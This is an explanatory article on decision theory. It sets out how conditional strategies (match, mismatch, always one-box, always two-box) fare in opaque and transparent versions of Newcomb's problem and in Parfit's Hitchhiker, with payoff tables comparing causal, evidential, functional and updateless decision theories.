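# Conditional strategies in Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker

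## What are the two problems, and what does it mean to condition a choice on the predictor's response?

Newcomb's problem and Parfit's Hitchhiker are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the consequences. In both, somebody predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor decides whether to put $1,000,000 in a box. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the predictor is a driver who decides whether to rescue a stranded traveller. Philosophers have argued about how to reason in such situations since 1969 without reaching a consensus.

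An agent might try making its choice depend on what the predictor has done, for example by acting one way if the box is full and another if it is empty. How well this works depends on the exact rules of each problem and on what the agent can find out.

### The two problems

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor studied the agent and forecast its choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nobody can change the contents now. The agent knows all of this except the forecast.

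| | Box full (predictor forecast one-boxing) | Box empty (predictor forecast two-boxing) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The predictor's response is the action it takes based on its forecast, either filling the box or leaving it empty. The prediction rule is the condition under which it fills the box.

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. According to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008), Nozick's version had two opaque boxes and gave no figure for the predictor's reliability. The agent had "enormous confidence" in the predictor. Later writers gave figures for its reliability, usually between 90% and 99%. Nozick also closed a loophole by having the predictor leave the box empty if it expects the agent to choose by flipping a coin.

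*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) requires the predictor to be right with the same probability about people who take one box and people who take two. This probability is the predictor's accuracy, written q below. A high overall success rate would not be enough, because if 99 people in 100 took both boxes, a predictor that forecast two-boxing for everybody would be right 99% of the time without any skill at telling people apart. It would never fill a box, so every one-boxer would get nothing. Neal also stipulates that the agent plays once, values money in proportion to its amount, and has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the box or left it empty. Thinking done earlier could causally influence the forecast, which would remove the puzzle.

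Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, begins with an agent dying in the desert. A driver who is very good at detecting lies will take the agent to the city only if she expects the agent to pay her on arrival, but she cannot enforce payment. Once in the city, the agent has already had the ride and seems to have no reason to pay.

### The arguments for two boxes and for one

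The argument for two-boxing comes from comparing the rows of the table one column at a time. If the box is full, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in each case, so it dominates one-boxing, and the agent doesn't need to know whether the box is full.

Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with a story in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. A friend of the agent helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is inside, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better. The friend will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent can therefore follow this advice without looking at the signal, and could do so even if the friend did not exist.

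The argument for one-boxing compares what each choice brings on average. Write M for the $1,000,000 and K for the $1,000. A one-boxer finds the money whenever the prediction is correct:

average for one-boxing = q × M + (1 − q) × 0 = qM

A two-boxer finds it only when the prediction is wrong, and collects the $1,000 regardless:

average for two-boxing = (1 − q) × (M + K) + q × K = (1 − q)M + K

One-boxers earn more when qM exceeds (1 − q)M + K. Moving the M terms to one side gives (2q − 1)M > K, and so

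q > 1/2 + K/(2M) = 0.5 + 1,000/2,000,000 = 0.5005

| Accuracy q | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $51,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

So the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The threshold is close to one half because $1,000 is so small compared with $1 million. With $100,000 in the transparent box, it would be 0.55. If the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, the same algebra shows that one-boxers do better on average when the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001. For example, if the predictor were right about 60% of one-boxers and only 45% of two-boxers, one-boxers would still average $600,000, against $551,000 for two-boxers.

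This low threshold is relevant to the common complaint that the problem is science fiction. Neal argues that someone could already build a predictor accurate enough for the two arguments to conflict, by using statistical patterns in who chooses what. But Neal thinks near-perfect prediction would require simulating the participant's thoughts.

Both calculations are correct, but they use different probabilities that the box is full. The argument for one-boxing uses the probability that the box is full given a particular choice, which changes with the choice. The argument for two-boxing uses whatever probability the agent gives to a full box before choosing, and keeps it the same for both options.

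### Four decision theories

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents several formulations. In David Lewis's, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P(Hᵢ) × U(Hᵢ & A)

Each Hᵢ is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does, P is the agent's probability for that hypothesis, and U is the value of the result. Newcomb's problem needs only two hypotheses. Whatever the agent does, the opaque box is full with probability p or empty with probability 1 − p. One-boxing then has an expected utility of pM, and two-boxing has pM + K. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so a CDT agent takes both boxes however confident it is that the predictor has filled the opaque one.

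Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The formula swaps the plain probability of each state Sᵢ for its probability conditional on the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(Sᵢ & A)

With q at 0.99, this gives the table's expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so an EDT agent one-boxes. But the calculation fails if the agent gives an act probability zero, because probabilities conditional on that act are then undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that an EDT agent already certain of two-boxing therefore cannot evaluate one-boxing, and will two-box.

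In functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, an agent regards its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results, wherever someone runs or models the function. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must show the same answer to the same sum even though neither affects the other. A good predictor has, in effect, a model of the agent's function, so an FDT agent supposes that the box would very likely be full if the function returned "one-box" and very likely empty if it returned "two-box", and it therefore one-boxes. The theory's weak point is that a function has only one output for a given input, so the agent has to reason about what would follow if a piece of mathematics came out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out such dependencies,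 and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's 2009 post *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai imagined an agent that has access to its own source code and asks what would logically follow if that code returned one output instead of another on a given input. The agent does not first update its probabilities on what it sees. In the later form, which McAllister (2011) describes in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping f from inputs (observations) to outputs (acts) before looking at any input. It picks the best mapping, f\*, and on receiving input X it returns f\*(X). In the standard Newcomb problem the agent sees the same thing whatever the predictor did, so choosing a mapping amounts to choosing an act, and a UDT agent one-boxes.

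### Conditional strategies

A conditional strategy specifies what the agent does for each response the predictor might make. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has two possible responses and the agent has two choices, so there are four strategies.

| Strategy | If the box is full | If the box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-box | One-box |
| Always two-box | Two-box | Two-box |
| Match | One-box | Two-box |
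| Mismatch | Two-box | One-box |

These are McAllister's mappings when the input is the state of the box. Two of them ignore the input, but they belong on the list because that is also a way of dealing with the predictor's response.

Once an agent may play match or mismatch, the prediction rule needs more careful wording. "The predictor fills the box if it forecasts one-boxing" is clear for an agent who will one-box whatever the box contains, but unclear for one who would one-box on seeing a full box and two-box on seeing an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version with two transparent boxes, due to Gary Drescher, in which the predictor fills the box if and only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Other rules are possible, and a strategy's winnings can depend on the rule.

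### Three ways to use a prediction of the response

"Making one's choice depend on the predictor's response" can describe three kinds of reasoning, which lead to different conclusions in the standard problem.

An agent can treat the predictor's response as settled and choose the best reply to it. Suppose the agent studies the predictor's record and its own character and becomes 99% sure that the box is full. Its best reply is to take both boxes, as it would be if the agent were 99% sure that the box was empty. The forecast doesn't change the choice, because each possible response has the same best reply. This is the dominance argument again, and it is how a CDT agent reasons. An agent that reliably reasons like this is easy to predict, so it will usually find $1,000 and an empty box.

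An agent can instead treat the response as varying with its own act: if I take one box, the opaque box will be full, and if I take both, it will be empty. With a perfect predictor, the agent then compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box. EDT and FDT agents both reason this way in Newcomb's problem, but they interpret "if" differently. For an EDT agent, one-boxing is evidence that the box is full. An FDT agent thinks the forecast depends on the function that the agent is computing. The two agents choose differently in the smoking lesion case, where a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Yudkowsky and Soares's EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not model anyone's decision. Causal decision theorists reject the conditional when it is read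 as a claim about what the act would bring about. They hold that if a one-boxer with a full box had taken both, the box would still have been full.

An EDT agent reasons in this second way only while it doesn't know the predictor's response. Schwarz sets an exercise in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the box unless the agent pays £100,000. An EDT agent should pay, because at 95% accuracy, paying and then one-boxing blind is worth £950,000 − £100,000 = £850,000 on average. If the agent refuses and looks, its choice is no longer evidence about what is in the box, so it will take both boxes. A predictor who foresaw this has probably left the box empty, so refusing is worth only £51,000 on average.

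The last option is to adopt, in advance, a rule that covers every response. The agent asks which of the four strategies would be best to have, given that the predictor may be forecasting the strategy itself. UDT agents choose this way, and so do FDT agents in the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which the agent compares whole policies. The agent can follow such a rule only if it can see or compute the response. If the box is opaque and there is no other clue, it can't follow "one-box if full, two-box if empty." The agent does know the response when the boxes are transparent, or when it has reached the city in Parfit's Hitchhiker and so knows what the driver decided. In the cases discussed in *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the agent can't see the response but may be able to prove what it is.

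"Conditional decision theory" is the name of one informal proposal, not an established theory. *Breaking Newcomb's Problem with Non-Halting states* (Slimepriestess, 2022) describes an agent called Marion, who predicts the predictor and then takes both boxes if she expects the opaque box to be full and only the opaque box if she expects it to be empty. This is the mismatch strategy. Marion takes one box when she expects it to be empty because she thinks this will lead the predictor to fill it, after which she can take both. She therefore treats the predictor's response as fixed when she expects a full box, but as dependent on her act when she expects an empty one. Her reasoning goes in a circle, because if she will take one box, the predictor fills it, so she takes both, so the predictor leaves it empty, so she takes one.

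Slimepriestess accepts that Marion cannot win this way and adds a clause telling her to take only the opaque box if the reasoning never halts. With this clause, Marion gets $1,000,000, but by doing what an unconditional one-boxer does. A commenter, Anon User, objected that no general method can tell an endless loop from a very long one, and that the clause presupposes the right fallback, which a decision theory ought to supply. Another, Shmi, objected that an agent who can foil the predictor is no longer facing Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that the agent is predictable.

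### What counts as the right outcome

Here, a strategy gets the right outcome if it earns the highest payoff that the stated rules allow any kind of agent to obtain, averaged where the predictor can make mistakes. This standard is meant not to favour any of the theories in advance. With an opaque box and a perfect predictor, the highest payoff is $1,000,000. An agent could get the $1,001,000 in the table only by two-boxing after the predictor had forecast one-boxing, an error a perfect predictor never makes. With 99% accuracy, the highest average payoff is $990,000, from one-boxing. One two-boxer in a hundred receives $1,001,000, but two-boxers average $11,000.

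The phrase "of any kind" matters because a person facing a full box can always get $1,000 more at that moment by taking both boxes, but the standard also counts how likely an agent of that kind was to face a full box. A causal decision theorist can accept the standard as a measure of winnings and still deny that it measures rationality. The standard does conflict with the conjecture at the end of Slimepriestess's post that some decision theory could reliably win $1,001,000 in Newcomb's problem. An agent could do that only if it were reliably mispredicted, which an accurate predictor rules out.

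## What does each conditional strategy win when the agent can see the prediction?

An agent can't follow match or mismatch when the second box is opaque. Gary Drescher's 2006 version of the problem makes both boxes transparent, so the agent can. The agent sees a total of either $1,001,000 or $1,000, depending on whether the predictor has filled the second box, and then chooses. The payoffs are the same as before.

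The agent can now carry out any of the four strategies. Each strategy's payoff depends on the prediction rule, and no predictor could follow the most obvious rule for every agent.

### Filling the box according to what the agent actually does

The natural rule to carry over from the opaque version is that the predictor should fill the box if and only if the agent actually takes one box. The agent's strategy determines whether the predictor can follow this rule.

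A pair of response and choice is a self-consistent outcome if the agent is following its strategy and the prediction is correct. Under this rule, the two candidates are a full box with one-boxing and an empty box with two-boxing. A strategy allows the first if the agent would one-box when the box is full, and the second if the agent would two-box when it is empty.

| Strategy | If the box is full, the agent | If the box is empty, the agent | Self-consistent outcomes |
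|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | One-boxes (prediction correct) | One-boxes (prediction wrong) | One: $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | Two-boxes (prediction wrong) | Two-boxes (prediction correct) | One: $1,000 |
| Match | One-boxes (prediction correct) | Two-boxes (prediction correct) | Two: $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Mismatch | Two-boxes (prediction wrong) | One-boxes (prediction wrong) | None |

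The same result can be shown mathematically. For each response r that the predictor might make, let g(r) be the response that would have been correct, given how the agent reacts to r. An outcome is self-consistent if r is a fixed point of g, meaning that g(r) = r. With two possible responses, only four such functions exist, one for each strategy. For the two unconditional strategies, g is constant and has one fixed point. For match, g leaves each response unchanged, so both are fixed points. For mismatch, g swaps the two responses and has no fixed point.

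*Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an article on the reference website Arbital, uses the mismatching agent to show that no predictor can apply this rule to every possible agent. Even a predictor that knew everything about the agent's brain would fail. It could work out that the agent will do the opposite of whatever it forecasts, but it would still have to leave the box either full or empty, and both would be wrong. The agent only has to look at the box to know which prediction to contradict. If the box is opaque and there is no other clue to the prediction, the agent has the same information whatever the predictor did, so the problem doesn't arise.

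Match causes the opposite trouble, because both forecasts come true. If the predictor fills the box, the agent takes one box, and if the predictor leaves it empty, the agent takes two. The predictor keeps a perfect record either way, yet the agent's winnings differ by $999,000. So even perfect accuracy doesn't settle what a matching agent receives, and the predictor needs some further ground for its decision, such as a habit of leaving the box empty in doubtful cases. If it tossed a fair coin, a matching agent would average $500,500. (Match is a relative of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move in a repeated game.)

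### Four rules that a predictor can follow

Drescher's version avoids both problems because the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if it saw a full box. Each of the four strategies specifies that choice, and the choice stays the same whatever the predictor then does.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) draws a related distinction between predicting an agent's decision and predicting its decision rule, which determines how it decides given what it observes. A predictor can forecast the decision rule before the agent observes anything. But if the agent will see the forecast before deciding, its decision may depend on the forecast, and a predictor trying to forecast the decision itself can run into the circularity that makes mismatch impossible to predict.

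A rule based on the agent's strategy has to assign "full" or "empty" to each of the four strategies, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Most of them have little to do with Newcomb's problem. One, for example, fills the box for everybody. To keep the original incentives, the predictor should fill the box for an agent that always one-boxes and leave it empty for one that always two-boxes. That leaves two ways of treating match and two ways of treating mismatch, and therefore four rules:

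- Full-box rule: fill the box if the agent would one-box on seeing it full.
- Empty-box rule: fill the box if the agent would one-box on seeing it empty.
- Both rule: fill the box if the agent would one-box in both cases, and otherwise leave it empty.
- Either rule: fill the box if the agent would one-box in at least one of the cases.

With a perfect predictor, the strategies earn the following amounts.

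| Strategy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both rule | Either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Match | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Mismatch | $0 | $1,001,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |

The full-box rule is standard. Yudkowsky and Soares, MacDermott and colleagues, and Arbital all use it. The post *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* also uses it and assumes a perfect predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the version of Newcomb's problem with this rule is equivalent to Parfit's Hitchhiker.

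Mismatch has both the best and the worst results in the table. Under the full-box rule, the predictor sees that the agent would take both boxes if the second were full, so it leaves that box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box, as its strategy requires, and gets nothing. Under the empty-box rule, the predictor sees that the agent would take only the second box if it were empty, so it fills that box. The agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

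In the second case, the predictor correctly forecasts what the agent would do with an empty box, and because of that forecast the agent never faces one. This is roughly what Marion, the agent in Slimepriestess's proposal, was hoping for. Her reasoning was circular because the predictor was forecasting her actual choice. The empty-box rule removes that circularity, and her plan then earns the most that any agent could get.

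A perfect predictor prevents the agent from winning $1,001,000 in some versions of the problem, but not all. In the opaque version, the agent can't win that amount because the predictor forecasts the choice the agent actually makes. Under the full-box rule, the agent could win it only by taking both boxes when the second is full, and the predictor fills the second box only for agents who wouldn't do that.

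An agent that doesn't know which rule the predictor uses has good reason to always one-box, because only that strategy earns $1,000,000 under all four rules. With a perfect predictor, match never earns more than always one-boxing. Mismatch earns $1,000 more under the "empty-box" and "either" rules but nothing under the other two. The agent would need to be more than 1,000,000/1,001,000 (about 99.9%) sure that the predictor was using one of the two favourable rules to prefer mismatch to always one-boxing.

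### Predicting by simulation

*Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how a predictor might simulate the agent to make its prediction. It describes the same four strategies, calling the matching agent a "conformist" and the mismatching agent a "rebel." It then compares three procedures that differ in how many simulations the predictor runs.

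With one simulation, the predictor shows a simulated agent either a full box or an empty one. It fills the real box if the simulated agent takes one box and leaves it empty if the simulated agent takes two.

With two simulations, the predictor tests how the agent reacts to both situations. The predictor fills the box if the agent one-boxes both times and leaves it empty if the agent two-boxes both times. It needs a default response for agents that one-box in only one simulation.

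The "1.5" procedure runs the second simulation only when necessary. The predictor first simulates one situation. If the agent's choice fits it, meaning that the agent one-boxes on seeing a full box or two-boxes on seeing an empty one, the predictor stops and sets up the real boxes the same way. If the choice doesn't fit, the predictor simulates the other situation. If neither choice fits, it uses the default.

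| Procedure | Shown first | Always one-box | Always two-box | Match | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation | Full box | Full | Empty | Full | Empty |
| One simulation | Empty box | Full | Empty | Empty | Full |
| "1.5" simulations | Full box | Full | Empty | Full | Default |
| "1.5" simulations | Empty box | Full | Empty | Empty | Default |
| Two simulations | Either | Full | Empty | Default | Default |

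Simulating the agent once with a full box is equivalent to using the full-box rule, and simulating it once with an empty box is equivalent to using the empty-box rule. Either way, the predictor sees only one of the agent's two reactions, so it can't tell all four strategies apart. If it simulates the agent only with a full box, it can't distinguish match from always one-boxing, or mismatch from always two-boxing.

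The "1.5" procedure searches for a self-consistent outcome. The predictor tries one response, checks whether the agent would make it correct, and tries the other if not. A matching agent has two self-consistent outcomes and gets whichever the predictor tries first, so it receives $1,000,000 or $1,000 depending on the order of the simulations. The predictor recognises a mismatching agent by finding no self-consistent outcome.

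Once the default is fixed, the "1.5" and two-simulation procedures also reduce to the four rules. The post suggests that an empty box is the more natural default. With that default, two simulations give the both rule. The "1.5" procedure gives the full-box rule if the predictor starts with a full box, and the both rule if it starts with an empty one. With a full box as the default, two simulations give the either rule. The "1.5" procedure gives the either rule if the predictor starts with a full box, and the empty-box rule if it starts with an empty one.

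| Procedure | Rule if the default is empty | Rule if the default is full |
|---|---|---|
| "1.5" simulations, full box first | Full-box rule | Either rule |
| "1.5" simulations, empty box first | Both rule | Empty-box rule |
| Two simulations | Both rule | Either rule |

The post also describes a third response, in which the predictor empties both boxes, including the one that normally holds $1,000. The predictor could do this to both matching and mismatching agents to discourage any strategy that depends on what the agent sees. Matching agents would then get nothing, even though they would have one-boxed if they had seen the $1,000,000. Alternatively, the predictor could empty both boxes only for mismatching agents, since only they make a correct prediction impossible, and choose randomly between the two ordinary responses for matching agents.

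None of these procedures covers an agent that chooses partly at random. According to the post, the predictor could estimate such an agent's probabilities by running each simulation many times, provided the randomness is genuine, but it would then need a separate policy for agents that one-box only most of the time.

The details of that policy matter. Suppose an agent would one-box with probability p on seeing a full box, and would always two-box on seeing an empty one. If the predictor fills the box whenever p is above one half, an agent with p = 0.51 averages $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $1,000 = $1,000,490, which is more than a reliable one-boxer gets. The predictor can remove this advantage by filling the box with probability p. The agent then averages

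p × [M + (1 − p)K] + (1 − p) × K = pM + (1 − p²)K

where M is the $1,000,000 and K the $1,000, as before. At p = 0.51 this comes to about $510,740. The average keeps rising with p up to $1,000,000 at p = 1, so randomising no longer pays. Nozick's way of closing the loophole, leaving the box empty for anyone expected to choose at random, would give the agent $1,000.

### When the predictor can be wrong

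Arbital stipulates a predictor that could make a mistake. It has been right in a couple of dozen games, or is right 99% of the time but not 99.9%. If the predictor were known to be perfect, an agent who saw a full box under the full-box rule could infer that it would take one box. Two-boxing would be impossible given what the agent saw, so it would be evaluating an option it knew it wouldn't take. This is a particular problem for EDT, which needs the probability of each outcome conditional on two-boxing. A small chance of error makes both options possible.

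The accuracy q also needs a slightly different meaning here. Under the full-box rule, it is the probability that the predictor correctly forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Observers can check this only when the box is full, because otherwise they never find out what the agent would have done with a full one. In Arbital's story, everyone who has seen a full box has one-boxed, while some of the people who found an empty box have been indignant. According to Arbital, these people are probably wrong about what they would have done, given how well the predictor has performed in the cases that can be tested.

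Under the full-box rule, the predictor should fill the box for an agent using Match, because that agent would one-box on seeing it full. If the predictor mistakenly leaves the box empty, the agent takes both boxes, and the mistake looks to an onlooker like a correct prediction of two-boxing.

To calculate what each strategy earns, assume that the predictor has probability q of giving the response the full-box rule requires and probability 1 − q of giving the other response.

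- Always one-box: the box should be full. The average is q × M + (1 − q) × 0 = qM.
- Always two-box: the box should be empty. The average is q × K + (1 − q) × (M + K) = (1 − q)M + K.
- Match: the box should be full. The average is q × M + (1 − q) × K.
- Mismatch: the box should be empty. The average is q × 0 + (1 − q) × (M + K).

The first two formulas are the same as in the opaque problem. At 99% accuracy, always one-boxing averages $990,000, always two-boxing $11,000, match $990,010, and mismatch $10,010.

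Match beats always one-boxing by (1 − q)K on average, which is 0.01 × $1,000 = $10. The full-box rule depends only on how the agent reacts to a full box, and both strategies take one box in that case, so they are equally likely to find the $1,000,000. They differ only when the predictor mistakenly leaves the box empty. The matching agent then takes the $1,000, while the agent that always one-boxes gets nothing. The advantage disappears when the predictor is perfect and grows as the predictor gets worse, reaching $100 at 90% accuracy.

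*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) makes the same point about an FDT agent. The prediction concerns only how the agent responds to a full box, so the agent is free to take the $1,000 if an error leaves it with an empty one.

Yudkowsky and Soares get the same numbers in a different way. They calculate an FDT agent's expected winnings from each possible response to a full box, using t for the probability that the agent would two-box on seeing an empty one. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing on a full box is worth $990,000 + $10t, and two-boxing on a full box is worth $10,010 + $990t. (Their paper misprints the $10,010, but its calculation is right.) Setting t to 0 or 1 in each formula gives the averages for the four strategies. One-boxing on a full box is better whatever t is, and they add that the correct value of t is 1, so their FDT agent plays match.

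The $10 advantage depends on the predictor using a rule that rewards match. The next table gives the averages at 99% accuracy under all four rules. Here q is now the probability that the predictor responds as its rule requires.

| Strategy | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Both rule | Either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Always two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |
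| Match | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 | $990,010 |
| Mismatch | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 | $990,990 |

A matching agent takes the $1,000 when the other box is empty. Compared with always one-boxing, this gains it $10 on average under the full-box and either rules, but loses it $979,010 on average under the other two. An agent choosing between match and always one-boxing should therefore prefer match only if it thinks the chance of facing one of those other two rules is less than 10 in 979,020, or about 1 in 98,000. Most people who hear the transparent-box problem described in ordinary language could not be that sure which rule the speaker meant.

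### Conditioning on something other than the box

A transparent box can also give the agent information about the outside world. Arbital describes a trick it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota. Suppose the agent has until the end of the day to choose, and decides that if the box is full, it will one-box only if the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, rises that day. To predict the agent's choice, the predictor has to forecast the market. If the agent then sees a full box, it can infer that the index will probably rise, and it can borrow money to buy short-term call options, which pay off if the index rises. At the end of the day, the agent must still take one box or two depending on whether the index rose.

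The plan reduces the agent's winnings from the boxes. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the index rises on half of all days. On the other half, the agent finds an empty box and gets $1,000, so it averages $500,500 from the boxes, compared with $1,000,000 from always one-boxing. The plan is worthwhile only if the trading profits average more than the $499,500 difference. According to Arbital, an advance prediction could easily be worth more than a million dollars.

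The agent might also try to profit from an empty box by buying put options, which pay off if the index falls. This requires more care, because the agent learns from an empty box what it would have done at the end of the day if the box had been full. It can use that to predict the actual market only if its own trades don't affect the index and it is confident that it would have adopted the same plan on seeing a full box.

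A predictor that can forecast a person's choices might be bad at forecasting share prices. In that case, the agent's plan would make its choice harder to predict, and the stated accuracy would no longer apply to that choice.

### What the decision theories recommend

Suppose a 99% accurate predictor uses the full-box rule and the agent finds the box full. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the agent can see $1,001,000 and nothing it does now will remove any of that money.

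EDT also recommends two-boxing, although it recommends one-boxing when the box is opaque. The agent already knows that the box is full, so one-boxing would give it no further good news. According to Arbital, an EDT agent that learned it was going to take both boxes would conclude that the predictor had made its first mistake, rather than that its eyes were deceiving it and the box was really empty. Given a full box, two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000.

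Both theories also recommend two-boxing when the box is empty, so agents who follow them always two-box and average $11,000. A CDT agent averages the same amount in the opaque problem. An EDT agent averages $990,000 there, so seeing the box costs it $979,000.

When the agent sees a full box, FDT recommends taking only that box, even though the agent can see that it would get $1,000 more by taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure returned "two-box" when given a full box as input. The predictor would very likely have forecast this and left the box empty, which contradicts what the agent sees. If the agent sees an empty box, it takes both, because the predictor's response didn't depend on what it would do in that case.

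MacDermott and colleagues set out the difference in terms of what each theory holds fixed. In their notation, D is the agent's decision, D̃ is the decision rule behind it, U is the agent's utility, and "do" marks something that the agent imagines changing by intervention. The three theories tell an agent who has observed a full box to maximise different quantities:

CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs = full]

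EDT: E[U | D = d, Obs = full]

FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

In the opaque problem, an EDT agent's decision is evidence about its decision rule, which is evidence about the prediction. Once the agent has seen the prediction, its decision gives no further evidence about it, so an EDT agent makes the same choice as a CDT agent. FDT's formula doesn't include the observation, so an FDT agent evaluates each decision rule as if it didn't yet know whether the box was full.

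MacDermott and colleagues conclude that FDT recommends one-boxing here because of this last feature, called updatelessness. A version of CDT that ignored the observation in the same way would also one-box, so the result doesn't depend on FDT's unusual idea that an agent can treat the output of a mathematical function as something to intervene on.

Arbital gives a different explanation, based on timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's. In its original form, the theory does update on observations. An agent following it accepts that the box is full but concludes that the box would have been empty if its algorithm had produced the output "take both boxes," so it one-boxes without being updateless. The two explanations are compatible. An agent can one-box by leaving the observation out of its calculation, or by including it and reasoning as timeless decision theory does. Arbital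 adds that the second method happens to get the highest score in this problem but not in every problem of the same kind.

It can be hard to accept leaving out an observation that the agent has plainly made. The post on the "Erasure framing" discusses an earlier account in which the agent had to forget having seen that the box was full. The post's author had always found this requirement somewhat shaky and came to think there was a better way to describe the situation.

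Under the full-box rule, an agent can work out the best reaction to a full box without settling what it would do with an empty one. It can't do this under the both rule. Suppose it is sure that it would two-box on seeing an empty box. It would then average $10,990 as a matching agent if it one-boxed on a full box, and $11,000 if it two-boxed, so it should two-box. Likewise, if it is sure that it would two-box on a full box, it should two-box on an empty one, for an average of $11,000 instead of $10,010. An agent that considers each reaction separately can therefore settle on always two-boxing, because changing either reaction alone would lower its average, even though changing both would raise it to $990,000.

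UDT avoids this because the agent compares whole strategies. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also avoids it, although they say the difference doesn't affect the problems in their paper. An agent that compares whole strategies picks the one with the highest figure in the relevant column of the table for 99% accuracy. It plays match under the full-box rule, always one-boxes under the both rule, and plays mismatch under the other two.

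EDT and CDT agents might still get the money by binding themselves in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that both would commit to one-boxing if they knew beforehand that they would face the problem. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* gives an example for EDT with a perfect predictor. Before looking at the boxes, the agent can put $1,001 in escrow, which it will get back only if it takes one box. If it then finds the box full, taking both would gain it $1,000 but lose it $1,001, so it takes one.

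Whether EDT recommends making the deposit depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A short-sighted EDT agent sees no benefit, because getting $1,000,000 with the escrow money returned is worth the same as getting $1,000,000 without using escrow. It would refuse if there were even a small fee. An agent that anticipates its later choice realises that without the deposit it will take both boxes and find only $1,000, so it makes the deposit and gets $1,000,000. The post treats this reasoning as sound but leaves open whether it fits the textbook account of how an EDT agent plans ahead. It also suggests that an agent might one-box without a deposit if it thought it could be inside the predictor's simulation.

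The escrow arrangement commits the agent to one-boxing even when the box is empty, since taking the $1,000 would again cost it $1,001. This makes no difference with a perfect predictor. With a 99% accurate predictor using the full-box rule, the agent would do better if it lost the deposit only for taking both boxes when the second one is full. That would make it a matching agent and raise its average payoff by $10.

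## Does a conditional strategy get the hitchhiker out of the desert?

The rule "pay if the driver gives me a ride" gets a stranded agent to the city. An agent that instead waits to see whether the driver has given it a ride, and then does whatever is best for itself, stays in the desert. Both strategies make the agent's choice depend on the driver's response, but an agent that treats the ride as settled will always prefer to keep its money, and the driver can foresee this.

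### Parfit's case and later versions

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined his car breaking down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and promises her a great reward for taking him home, but he can pay only when they get there. Parfit assumes that he is "transparent," meaning he can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also assumes that he is "never self-denying," meaning he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The driver knows this too, so he spends the night in the desert.

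Parfit used this story to examine the Self-interest Theory, the view that the supremely rational aim for each person is that their own life go as well as possible. The man in the desert has never done anything he believed would be worse for him, yet he would have been better off if he had been trustworthy. Nobody dies in the story, and it mentions no sums of money.

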